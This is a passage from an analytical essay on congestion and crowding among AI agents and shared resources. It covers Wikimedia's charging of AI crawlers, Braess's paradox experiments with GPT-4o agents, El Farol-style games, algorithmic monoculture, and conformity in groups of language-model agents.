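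Such a signature can prove that a request comes from the Internet Archive, but its absence doesn't prove that a visitor is a bot, because most people have no signature either. A host that trusts only identified visitors also makes access harder for anonymous readers. Wikimedia compromises by giving higher limits to visitors with stronger identification, while still letting anonymous users in with a lower download limit. Unlike a rule that only punishes known bots, this gives honest operators a reason to identify themselves.

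Signatures could also let a host trace a short-lived agent to the company that runs it. Wikimedia's staff needed such a method when they had to work out for themselves that OpenAI was probably behind some of the activity on Wikimedia. The foundation has asked AI companies to make their systems easy for hosts to identify, so that hosts can choose how the systems use their services.

### Charging for access

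A host that can recognise its heaviest users can also charge them. In January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation announced partnerships with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity. *AI Giants Share Wikipedia's Costs* describes how the deals make Wikipedia's data easier for AI companies to use in exchange for financial support. The paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, supplies current, structured data in bulk. Reading Wikipedia and moderate automated use remain free.

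A charge based on the load that a company causes would resemble a Pigouvian tax. To match the actual costs, the charge would have to be higher for an obscure, uncached page than for a popular one, and higher when the connections are nearly full. A flat annual fee would not discourage additional requests, but it could reduce the load if it came with a single feed of changes that made crawling unnecessary.

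Some people object that paid access could turn a commons into private property. In *Mining the commons*, Khattar and Kostakis (2026) compare Wikimedia's deals to enclosure, as when landowners in early modern England fenced off common land. In their view, AI companies turn the work of volunteers into private models worth billions, and an encyclopedia that depends on those companies for money may start to adapt its plans to them. A company that pays a large part of the budget can influence those plans by threatening to leave.

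Khattar and Kostakis propose a levy on large-scale commercial use. In their view, payment becomes a form of enclosure when the terms are secret, Wikimedia depends on a few payers, and the community has no real oversight of negotiations. They suggest capping the share of the budget that can come from any one company or sector, and spending some of the revenue on smaller language editions. A cap would reduce the companies' influence, but beyond a certain point it would also prevent Wikimedia from recovering the costs they cause. With only a handful of large payers, Wikimedia might reach that point quickly.

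Their comparison with fenced land is imperfect because Wikipedia's articles stay open to everyone. HaeB raised a more concrete danger, which is that the foundation could block mass downloads without offering another way to get a complete copy. People who think the foundation is running Wikipedia badly would then be unable to use their right to copy the whole project and continue it elsewhere. HaeB credits the possibility of such a split with helping to keep advertisements off the site. People could lose this ability without anybody intending it, since copying the media library at the old speed limit would take nine years. Offering free bulk copies to everyone and charging for constant updates would avoid much of the problem.

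Charging also depends on keeping out those who don't pay. Suppose a company can buy access for $100,000 a year, or spend $40,000 to scrape the same pages through home internet connections that disguise its crawler. Hiding saves it $60,000 and puts honest competitors at a disadvantage, like the hockey player who is the only one wearing a helmet. A host can make evasion more expensive with better detection, or make paid access more attractive by offering fresher and cleaner data than scraping provides. Clubic's *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* reports that Wikimedia was planning to do both in July 2026, with stricter limits on the heaviest automated use and a paid service for large companies.

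## Braess's paradox and selfish routing

Shared resources usually suffer because people use them more, but in Braess's paradox an extra route leaves all travellers worse off, even though the same people make the same journeys as before. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described the paradox in 1968 using a network of roads. His network is an example of a *congestion game*, in which how good an option is depends on how many people choose it.

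### Eighteen travellers and a free bridge

Amnon Rapoport and colleagues tested the paradox on people in an experiment published in 2009. Goodyear, Guo and Johari later gave the same network to AI agents in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025). Eighteen travellers go from O to D through either L or R. Each route has a narrow leg, which costs each traveller 10 times the number of travellers on it, and a wide leg, which always costs 210. The narrow leg comes first on the L route and last on the R route.

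If nine travellers take each route, everyone pays 90 + 210 = 300. Anyone who switched would be the tenth on the other route and pay 310, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is also the social optimum.

Now somebody builds a free bridge from L to R, which lets travellers use both narrow legs and skip the wide ones. The first person to cross it pays only 190. Even with all 18 travellers on it, a narrow leg costs 180, less than the 210 for a wide leg, so taking the bridge is a dominant strategy. All 18 take it, and each pays 180 + 180 = 360. Anyone who switched back to an old route alone would pay 390.

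The old routes are still there, so if everyone ignored the bridge, they would all be back at 300. But any one of them could then save 110 by crossing it, just as each hockey player gains by taking off the helmet. The table shows what happens as more people use the bridge and the rest divide evenly between the old routes.

| Travellers on the bridge | Cost of the bridge route | Cost of the old routes | Average cost |
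|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 200 | 310 | 298 |
| 10 | 280 | 350 | 311 |
| 14 | 320 | 370 | 331 |
| 18 | 360 | – | 360 |

The bridge helps slightly if only two people cross it. It does harm because nobody who crosses has to consider the delay they cause the others.

### How bad selfish routing can get

The *price of anarchy* is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the total cost at the social optimum. With the bridge open, it is 6,480/5,360, or about 1.21. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 if costs rise linearly with traffic and each traveller is a negligible part of it.

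A short proof of the 4/3 bound uses the same fact about products as the model of the shared data channel. Suppose a road's travel time is *af* + *b* when *f* travellers use it in equilibrium, and that *f*\* would use it at the optimum. Everybody in equilibrium is already on a fastest route, so if travel times stayed fixed, moving everyone to their optimal routes would not reduce the total. This fixed-time total exceeds the optimal total by *af*\*(*f* − *f*\*) on each road. Since *f*\* and *f* − *f*\* add up to *f*, their product is at most *f*²/4, and the excess is at most a quarter of the total time travellers spend on that road in equilibrium. The equilibrium total is then at most the optimal total plus a quarter of itself, which makes it at most 4/3 of the optimum.

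*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) says that Roughgarden and Tardos viewed their result optimistically, as a limit on the damage that selfish behaviour can do. But a modest rise in costs can take away most of what people gain from a journey. In Rapoport's experiment, participants received 400 points each round and kept what they did not spend on travel. In equilibrium, adding the bridge would raise their travel costs by 20%, from 300 points to 360, and reduce their earnings by 60%, from 100 points to 40.

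The 4/3 bound also fails when delays rise more steeply. Suppose one road always takes an hour, and another takes *x*¹⁰ hours, where *x* is the share of drivers on it. The second road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends an hour. If a tenth of the drivers used the first road instead, the others would need only 0.35 hours, and the average would be 0.41 hours. The price of anarchy is therefore above 2.4. Delays on a computer server can also rise steeply when it is nearly full, so the 4/3 bound may not apply there.

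### Tolls and deliberate delays

A toll can make travellers take account of the delay they cause. Each extra traveller on a narrow leg adds 10 to the travel time of everyone else on it, so the right toll is 10 times the number of other users. This is a Pigouvian tax, like the fee for fishing boats.

If two people use the bridge, each narrow leg has ten users and a toll of 90. Travellers on the old routes then pay 310 + 90 = 400, while those on the bridge pay 200 + 180 = 380. If a third person crossed, the toll on one of the narrow legs would rise to 100. That person would pay 400 either way, so they have no reason to switch.

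The tolls raise 1,800. If each traveller gets 100 back, 16 pay 300 and the other two pay 280, so nobody is worse off than before the bridge existed. Without the refund, everybody would pay more than the 360 they paid when the bridge was free and overcrowded.

Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan report that reviews of road pricing find more benefits than costs. But the benefits come mainly from people driving less, so it is unclear how much tolls improve the routes drivers choose. Richer drivers may barely notice a toll that forces others to change their plans.

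*Coordination mechanisms* change the delays themselves. *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (2026) describes how a designer can deliberately slow some resources so that selfish users distribute themselves better. In the network above, raising the bridge's delay to 120 would be enough to stop everyone from using it, and each traveller would then have a total delay of 300. This requires no payments, but it also stops the two travellers who could have crossed usefully.

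### What people and GPT-4o agents did

Rapoport's participants played in groups of 18 for 40 rounds. When the bridge was open, an average of 14.8 players took it, and they moved closer to the equilibrium with practice. Based on how many took each route, the average cost was at least 337, compared with about 300 if they had split evenly without the bridge.

Goodyear and colleagues replaced the people with 18 copies of GPT-4o, which also played 40 rounds. A language model has no memory of earlier rounds unless the prompt describes them, so the researchers tried eight descriptions. Agents received either the full transcript of their earlier instructions and answers or a compact summary. They saw either everyone's routes or only their own. They learned either their payoff or their *regret*, the number of extra points they could have earned on the best route, given what the others did. The table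 shows the average number of agents on the bridge.

| What agents learned about earlier rounds | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone's routes, own payoff** | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| **Everyone's routes, own regret** | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| **Own routes, own payoff** | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| **Own routes, own regret** | 17.5 | 17.7 |

The same model could therefore use the bridge much less or much more than people do, depending on how the prompt described past rounds. Agents who were shown their regret could see directly that they had missed a better route. Based on anecdotal observations from some of the agents' explanations, the researchers suspect that agents with a full transcript often reacted only to the latest round, and that agents who saw everyone's routes drew wrong conclusions about what the others would do next.

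Once the bridge existed, agents that played closer to equilibrium did worse as a group. With an average of 17.7 agents on the bridge, the cost per agent averaged about 357, nearly the worst possible for agents who all play sensibly. Goodyear and colleagues count a description as better when it brings agents closer to equilibrium. That is reasonable for testing whether a model understands the game, but people trying to get to D would be worse off with such a description.

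The agents that used the bridge least, those with full transcripts, were confused in both networks rather than cooperating, though. They did badly without the bridge, where the equilibrium is also the optimum. On average, only about 15% of them took the less crowded route, while an even split would have put half of them there. A 15–3 split has an average cost of 340, compared with 300 for an even one. Their confusion happened to do less harm with the bridge because the equilibrium there was bad.

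A principal whose agent is confused also has a strong reason to fix the confusion. When only 4.7 agents used the bridge on average, one more agent could have saved about 84 by joining them. But if every principal gives its agent the clearest summary, all the agents find the bridge, nearly all the savings disappear, and everyone is worse off.

### Newer models on two roads

Nobody appears to have repeated the bridge experiment with newer models, and GPT-4o is more than two years old. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini in a simpler game with two identical roads and no bridge, in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. Each road takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on it. An even split is both the equilibrium and the optimum, and each trip then takes 60 minutes.

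Each of 50 agents had the travel times of its own last five trips. With no other information, nearly all changed roads every morning, and the average trip took 96 minutes. When the researchers told them which road had been less crowded the day before, the average fell to 64 minutes. After the researchers added a warning that many drivers would see the same tip and switch, about 96% of the agents ended up on one road, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

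With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. These agents lost time because they didn't make a switch that would have benefited them individually. Travellers on the bridge lose time because they all make the choice that benefits them individually. A smarter agent would therefore help in the two-road game but not at the bridge.

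Claude Haiku and Gemini also became less willing to follow the tip after the warning, but they did not converge on one road. Groups of 20 people stayed close to an even split. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80, because the people took the road that the agents avoided. If the agents had been choosing roads on behalf of real people, those people would have had longer journeys than the ones who chose for themselves.

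Other language-model agents have done better at choosing between two roads. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 agents settled into a stable split within 20 simulated days. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) notes that such agents find it especially hard to reach a stable outcome when the equilibrium requires them to choose at random. In the bridge network, one route is always best, so agents don't need to choose at random and this difficulty would not protect them from the paradox.

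### Simple learners that cooperate by accident

Agents that learn by trial and error can avoid the worst outcome without meaning to. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) simulated 100 agents in a Braess network where the average journey takes 2 units of time in equilibrium and 1.5 at the optimum, which is the full 4/3 ratio.

The agents used Q-learning, a basic form of machine learning. Each agent kept an estimate of how long every route took and normally chose the route with the lowest estimate, but 1% of the time it picked at random. After each trip, it moved its estimate for that route towards the actual time, closing a fraction of the gap called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.6, an estimate of 1.6 becomes 1.84 after a trip that takes 2.

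The average travel time moved in cycles, rising gradually towards 2 and then dropping suddenly towards the optimum. Agents update only their estimate for the route they have just taken, so their estimates for the other routes go out of date. When the combined route becomes slow, many agents switch to a route they remember as faster, and they take a while to discover that the combined route is quick again. Agents with learning rates between about 0.6 and 0.8 had the shortest average journeys, which were shorter than in equilibrium, although none of them was trying to help the others.

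This accidental cooperation is unlikely to last when a different designer chooses each agent's learning rate. If everyone else's agent has a rate of 0.6, a designer does better by choosing about 0.01, because random fluctuations mislead a slow learner less. But a fast learner does better when all the others learn slowly. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax found no single rate that all designers would want to keep, and they conclude that designers who each choose what is best for their own agent achieve little or no cooperation.

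The same conflict arises over information: each agent benefits from learning how the routes it did not take performed, but when all agents have this information, the cycles weaken or disappear and the average journey becomes longer. GPT-4o agents that saw their regret, which is similar information, also used the bridge more. The two experiments used very different agents, so their agreement is some evidence that the effect does not depend on one kind of AI.

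### Better information and steering

Learning that a route exists can hurt the people who learn of it. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues call this the *informational Braess' paradox*. Suppose the bridge is open but nobody knows about it, so all 18 travellers pay 300. A navigation app then tells 14 of them. They all cross and pay 320 each, while the four who still don't know pay 370. If only one traveller had learned of the bridge, that traveller would have paid 190, so each of the 14 would have benefited from the information if the others had not received it.

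The app could not solve the problem by advising drivers to avoid the bridge. Crossing saves at least 30 whatever the others do, so well-informed drivers who care only about their own journey would ignore the advice.

Q-learners are easier to influence because they act on estimates that may be wrong. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan designed a recommender system that sends each agent a signal before it chooses. Each agent keeps separate estimates for each signal, so the recommender's choice of signal determines which estimates the agent uses. The recommender can then reinforce the estimates that lead to socially useful choices. In simulations with 100 to 900 agents, this brought the system close to the social optimum, and it worked better when the recommender had more signals to choose from. Random signals gave worse results than no signals. A signal that never changes has no effect, since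 the agent then learns as if there were no signal.

The method requires the recommender to know the agents' estimates, which separate principals might not want to disclose. It also works by making agents believe that the combined route is worse than it is, which the researchers call "tricking" them. A principal who noticed could gain by having its agent ignore the signals. The group might still be better off with the recommender, but it would need a way to keep its members from leaving.

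Some agents may follow the crowd. *Games with Rational and Herding Players* (Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show that adding a link can improve traffic if many travellers copy the majority and somebody can influence which way they go. If nobody can, the new link may make traffic worse, and in the paper's example the paradox occurs under a wider range of conditions than when everyone is rational.

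Sending different messages to different agents can also help when the problem is an uneven split. In an experiment by Ezaki and colleagues with 20 agents, the average trip took 71 minutes when all received the previous day's travel times and 95 minutes when all received the tip and the warning. It took 65 minutes when five received the tip and the warning and the other 15 received the travel times. The warned agents tended to avoid the road that the others preferred. But varying the messages would not help at the bridge, where each agent gains by crossing even if it knows exactly what the others will do.

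### Where AI agents could meet the paradox

Besides congestion, Braess's paradox requires a new option that lets users combine congested parts of the network and avoid parts that don't get congested. Users must also choose separately and pay nothing for the delay they cause.

Real road networks can meet these conditions. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, cite earlier work for the claim that the paradox has occurred in New York, Boston and Seoul. Such cases are hard to interpret because opening or closing a road can also change how many people drive. But new connections often help. In their simplified model of the Amsterdam metro, the North–South line, which opened in 2018, reduced the total cost by 24%, and the equilibrium was optimal before and after. However, the passengers who learned fastest in their simulations gained most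 from new routes.

Navigation apps and self-driving cars are the most direct AI counterparts, since they choose among real roads for separate principals. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan cite theoretical work in which apps that send every driver along the shortest path cause or worsen congestion. This work makes the paradox plausible for such systems, but it doesn't document an app slowing all its users by showing them an extra road.

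Researchers have also studied the paradox in electricity grids and in the routing of data on the internet. A network whose routers all serve one goal can avoid it. Tao, Baxter and Weaver (2001), in *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing*, simulated six packets of data on a network where an extra path raises the equilibrium travel time from 83 to 92 per packet. They rewarded every router for reducing the travel time of all packets, not only its own. The routers learned to ignore the extra path and kept the travel time at 83, without sending each other any messages except the reward. This worked because the routers shared a reward, which routers belonging to competing companies would not have.

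For AI agents that share tools and services, Braess's paradox is so far only an analogy. Suppose 18 agents each have to search for documents and then analyse them. Each step has a shared service, which takes 10 seconds for every agent using it, and a private tool, which always takes 210 seconds. At first, results from the shared search work only with the private analysis tool, and results from the private search work only with the shared analysis service. When a free converter lets agents use both shared services, they all do, and each agent's wait rises from 300 seconds to 360, just as with the bridge.

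In practice, the provider of a busy service might add servers or raise its price, and either could prevent the problem. An agent's operator would struggle to notice the problem, because the agent's own tasks always finish sooner with the converter than without it. To learn whether the converter slowed everyone down, somebody would have to turn it off for all the agents at random times and compare the average waits.

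As in a fishery, the result depends on the number of independent decision-makers. If one company routed all 18 travellers to minimise their total cost, it would send two to four across the bridge, at an average cost of 298. Two companies with nine travellers each would together send ten across, at an average cost of 311. With six companies of three travellers each, all 18 would cross at a cost of 360 each, the same as if each traveller chose alone. A company whose app shows each driver the fastest route produces the same result as 18 travellers choosing separately, even if it is the only navigation company.

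## Crowding when agents choose alike

In the bridge network, crossing is best for each traveller whatever the others do. With many shared resources, though, an option is good only if few others choose it, so no option is always best. Agents that reason alike can then all make the same mistake at once. *Correlated choices* are choices that tend to coincide because the choosers share a model, data or signals.

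### The El Farol bar

The economist W. Brian Arthur described the best-known problem of this kind in 1994 and named it after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. *Shedding light on El Farol* (Challet, Marsili and Ottino, 2004) analyses a version in which 100 customers decide independently whether to go to the bar, which has 60 seats. Going is worthwhile if at most 60 people turn up, and otherwise staying at home is better. The customers know only how many people came in the past.

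Suppose a newspaper prints a forecast that everybody believes. If it predicts 40 customers, all 100 go, and if it predicts 80, nobody does. The forecast is wrong either way because everyone acts on it in the same way. Arthur's customers avoided this by using different rules to predict attendance, so on any given night some expected a crowd and others did not. According to *The Minority Game*, an introductory guide, attendance ends up fluctuating around the capacity.

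*Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) sets out the usual payoffs: a gain for going to an uncrowded bar, a loss for going to a crowded one and zero for staying at home. If the gain and the loss are both 1 point, any arrangement where exactly 60 people go is a Nash equilibrium, because anyone who joined them would be the 61st and lose a point. These equilibria give the highest possible total, 60 points, but it is difficult to decide who stays at home.

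If all the customers instead go at random with the same probability, they reach an equilibrium when each goes about 60% of the time. Anyone who goes then finds the bar crowded about half the time and gains nothing on average compared with staying at home. If everyone went only half the time, they would gain about 48 points in total, but each customer would then do better by going more often. These individual choices use up the whole benefit, as in Gordon's fishery.

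In 1997, Challet and Zhang's *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* simplified the problem into the *minority game*, in which players choose one of two sides and those on the less popular side win. With 101 players, at most 50 can win, and if they all reason the same way and choose the same side, nobody wins. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes the game as the bar problem with room for half the customers.

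### How much correlation it takes

In Schelling's beach example, everybody follows one forecast, but much weaker correlation can also overload a resource. Suppose 100 agents can use a service with 70 places, and each tries with probability 0.6. If they decide independently, more than 70 try only about 1.5% of the time. If they all follow one shared draw, all 100 try 60% of the time. The table shows what happens when some of the agents act as a bloc, all trying or all holding back, while the rest decide independently.

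| Agents in the bloc | How often demand exceeds 70 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 50 | 60% |
| 100 | 60% |

Average demand is 60 in every row. A bloc of half the agents causes overloads as often as a bloc of all of them, although the overloads are smaller.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) gives a general formula for the variance of total demand. If *N* agents each try with probability *p*, and any two agents' choices have correlation *ρ*, the variance is *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]. For the 100 agents above, a correlation of only 0.1 makes the variance almost 11 times as large and raises the standard deviation from about 5 to about 16.

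Agents can use the same model and still make independent choices if each copy makes its own random draw. But Mori and Johnson warn that copies that receive the same history reach the same conclusion. Agents that act for separate principals would often have different calendars, budgets and deadlines, which should reduce the correlation. It could still be high if the principals all want the same thing, such as concert tickets that go on sale at noon.

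### Seven small models and one resource

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete repeatedly for a resource with room for one to six of them. The agents ran on six small language models, with two agents sharing a model. One of the six was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Johnson argues that phones, cars and medical devices may run models of this size when they have no reliable internet connection.

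In each round, a model received the recent numbers of attempts, such as "3,1,2,4,", and assigned probabilities to the possible next numbers. A separate program, which had access to the capacity, added up the probabilities of all the numbers within it. The sum was the model's forecast of the chance that there would be room.

Each agent also had a disposition *d* between 0 and 1. An agent with a disposition of 1 followed its forecast, and one with a disposition of 0 did the opposite. If the forecast chance of room was *f*, the agent tried with probability *df* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*). It scored a point if it tried and there was room, or if it held back and the others overloaded the resource. Otherwise it lost a point.

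Johnson compared five setups:

- independent coin-flips
- identical models with dispositions that could adapt
- different models that always followed their forecasts
- different models with dispositions that could adapt
- different models with adaptable dispositions that also formed groups

At each capacity, the setups with different models ran 20 times, for 500 rounds each time. When there was room for fewer than about half the agents, the coin-flippers overloaded the resource least. When there was room for clearly more than half, groups of different models that could adapt almost never overloaded it. Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to population determines whether more sophisticated agents help or harm, and suggests that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should run the same cheap software on all the cars.

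The setup that did best under scarcity, though, was essentially a group of coin-flippers rather than language models. Each agent tried with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, which is 1/7 when there is one place. Seven such agents overload a single place about 26% of the time. Setting this probability requires knowing both the capacity and the number of agents, and the other agents never learned either. The comparison therefore also tests the value of knowing the capacity, and its result may reflect that knowledge more than the drawbacks of sophistication.

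The starting dispositions also make a crossover near one half likely, because they were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The table shows how often each agent would try if all the models made the same forecast.

| Disposition | Forecast: 10% chance of room | Forecast: 90% chance of room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.83 | 24% | 76% |
| 0.67 | 36% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.33 | 64% | 36% |
| 0.17 | 76% | 24% |
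| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| **Expected attempts** | **3.5** | **3.5** |

Whatever the models predict, about half the agents try for a place. That is far too many when there is only one place, but fits comfortably when there are six. The coin-flippers' average demand always equals the capacity, so they do better when places are scarce and worse when there are plenty. The agents' dispositions could change later, but Johnson reports that in the setup with groups, average demand stayed at around three to four even when there was room for more. Random starting dispositions gave similar results, but if Johnson drew them evenly, they would also average about one half.

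When the resource had room for only one agent, the agents that formed groups overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds, while those inclined to follow their forecasts won 84% of the time. Johnson describes this as individuals profiting from collective failure. But only one agent could use the resource in each of the other 8.5% of rounds, so at least nine-tenths of the followers' wins must have come from holding back while others overloaded it. Holding back avoided a wasted attempt, which helps a device with a small battery, but the followers hardly ever got the resource.

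A program outside the models formed the groups. It moved an agent to a new group when the agent's loyalty to its old one fell too low, and it favoured grouping agents with similar dispositions. The agents usually ended up in two opposing groups of three, with one left over. When there were two places, adding the groups reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points because it limited how many agents acted together. When places were plentiful, it slightly increased overload. Johnson leaves open whether real devices would form such groups on their own.

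### Are larger models worse?

Johnson also says that larger, more capable models did worse in the same kind of game. This claim comes from experiments in which Mori and Johnson had three or four agents compete for one or two places and told them how many players and places there were. In the main comparison, four agents competed for two places. Large models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, while small models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 53.8%. Agents that flipped coins would do so in 31%.

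Mori and Johnson warn that model size was not the only difference between the runs. The agents' personalities and the method of adding randomness may also have differed, and the results have no confidence intervals. With three large-model agents and one place, changing the personality prompt for all the agents from cautious to optimistic raised the overload rate from 25% to 89%. That 64-point difference is more than three times the gap between large and small models.

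Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. With two places, an overload requires at least three of the four agents to try. If the large models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, the agents must have contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds on average. Yet the paper puts 19 of the 20 large-model agents from its four-agent runs into a cluster of 42 agents whose average was 21%. Even if the other 23 had never contributed to an overload, the cluster's average would be above 21%.

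The agents' goal also matters, because they were prompted to score as many points as possible, not to keep demand within capacity. Mori and Johnson show that with three players and one place, the number of winners is highest when each player tries half the time, which overloads the resource in half of all rounds. So an agent can play well under its rules and still contribute to frequent overloads.

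The experiments suggest that language models are not naturally good at this game, since most groups did worse than coin-flippers. In an earlier study by Takata and colleagues, which Mori and Johnson cite, 20 agents could talk to each other, and attendance at their bar stayed only slightly above capacity. Neither experiment gives good reason to think that a more capable model will generally cause more crowding.

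### A better tool that leaves everyone worse off

Shared software can hurt its users even when it is more accurate than what they had before. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the applicants, either with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked applicant who is still available.

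Suppose one of three applicants is worth 100 to either firm and the other two are worth nothing. A human evaluator ranks the best applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks that applicant first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. The table shows the average value of each firm's hire, with firm A's first.

| | B uses the algorithm | B uses its own evaluator |
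|---|---|---|
| **A uses the algorithm** | 42.5, 42.5 | 50.5, 40.5 |
| **A uses its own evaluator** | 40.5, 50.5 | 44, 44 |

Each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, but both would do better if they each used their own evaluator. If the algorithm ranks an outstanding applicant last, both firms miss her. Separate evaluators are each less accurate, but they seldom make the same mistake. The result resembles Braess's paradox.

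Kleinberg and Raghavan proved, under fairly mild conditions, that for any level of accuracy among human evaluators, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt to their joint disadvantage. The harm can occur even when the algorithm works properly in ordinary conditions. But the proof covers only some levels of algorithm accuracy. In the example, if the algorithm ranked the outstanding applicant first 80% of the time and split the rest evenly, each firm would average 45, more than with its own evaluator.

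The loss also has a limit. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that the best possible total benefit is at most twice the total in the worst equilibrium, for any number of firms and sources of advice. This ratio is the price of anarchy, defined here with benefits rather than costs. In the example, the best total is 91, when one firm uses each method, and the equilibrium total is 85, so the ratio is about 1.07.

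Their argument compares the people each firm would hire at the optimum with those hired in equilibrium. If other firms have already taken at least half the value of the optimal hires by the time each firm's turn comes, the equilibrium total includes that half. Otherwise, more than half the value is still available, and the firms could on average get at least that much by switching to the advice they would use at the optimum. Since no firm in equilibrium gains by switching alone, the firms must already be getting at least half.

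The bound depends on the advice being right more often than wrong when it compares any two applicants. If a shared algorithm is systematically wrong, the loss can be much greater. The calculation also counts only the firms' gains. An applicant whom the algorithm underrates may be rejected everywhere, like the borrowers in the lending example, even if the firms lose little.

The same thing could happen to people who use AI agents to look for a flat or a plumber. If all the agents produce the same ranking, their users compete for the same few options and miss the same good alternatives. A user whose agent ranked the options differently might do better, but only if that agent was nearly as accurate as the others.

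### How groups of models reach agreement

In the hiring example, the firms agree because they have the same list. Language models may also agree by observing one another. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia randomly assigned each agent one of two meaningless options. The researchers then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it everyone else's current choice and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory and no reward for agreeing.

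Most models tended to follow the majority, with a strength given by a single number, the *majority force β*. If *m* is the share of agents that favour option A minus the share that favour B, an agent chooses A with probability ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1], a formula physicists also use for magnets. The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose that 60% of the agents favour A, so that *m* is 0.2. With a majority force of 2, the next agent chooses A with 69% probability, so the majority tends to grow. With a majority force of 0.5, the probability is only 55%, so the majority tends to shrink. The dividing line is a majority force of 1. Full agreement requires a force of about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

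Most models followed the majority less strongly as groups grew, so beyond a certain size they practically never agreed. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* compares these sizes with the 150 to 200 people who can supposedly socialise effectively without rigid rules. But ScienceAlert points out that people coordinate through relationships, institutions and shared goals, whereas these agents only saw a list of choices.

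More capable models generally followed the majority more strongly in this experiment. Other evidence is mixed. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a study by Weng and colleagues in which all eleven models conformed to others' answers, but larger ones were more independent. The results may differ because a model loses nothing by following the majority when the options are meaningless, while a capable model that knows the right answer has a reason to stick to it. The same paper cites Zhu and colleagues, who found that models conformed more when they were less certain.

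In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied agents that met only in pairs. At each meeting, both agents chose one of two words, and each gained 100 points if the words matched or lost 50 if they did not. The agents remembered only their last five meetings and knew nothing about the rest of the group, but nearly all the groups eventually settled on one word.

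Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 in practically all, although a single agent had almost no preference. A few early choices can decide the outcome by chance in a small group, but chance averages out as the group grows, so even a slight tendency in how the model responds to past meetings can determine the result.

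This tendency may even go against what individual agents prefer. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay", so testing one agent would give the wrong answer about the group. Flint and colleagues used copies of one model in each group, and groups of different models might behave differently. They simulated most of the meetings from the model's stored probabilities, which closely matched direct tests.

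Larger groups made agreement harder in the experiment by De Marzo and colleagues, but usually not in this one. The results are compatible because agents in the first experiment saw everybody's choice, while agents in this one earned points by matching one partner at a time. It is unsafe to apply either result to a system where agents interact in another way.

### Getting stuck on the wrong choice

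A group can also stay with an option that its members would not have chosen if the group had started evenly split. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) repeated the consensus experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. They added each model's bias, *h*, to the formula, so that an agent chooses the first opinion with probability ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}. In this formula, a strong majority can outweigh the bias.

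Groups of 50 agents using Gemma 3 27B always moved towards "gender self-identification" when they started evenly divided between it and "biological sex classification". When 90% of the agents started with "biological sex classification", almost every group stayed with it. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups moved to renewable energy from any starting point, because the agents' bias was stronger on this pair. The researchers estimated that groups could get stuck on the opinion their agents were biased against in more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma, 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT.

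The researchers also added agents that never changed their minds and later removed them. Adding 35 of these to the 50 ordinary agents permanently reversed the group's view on the gender question, but adding even 225 had no lasting effect on the energy question. The 35 agents made up about 41% of the group, which is not a small share, though the paper warns that small numbers of hostile agents can tip a group. "Misaligned" here means only that a group contradicts its members' own tendency, which may or may not match what people want.

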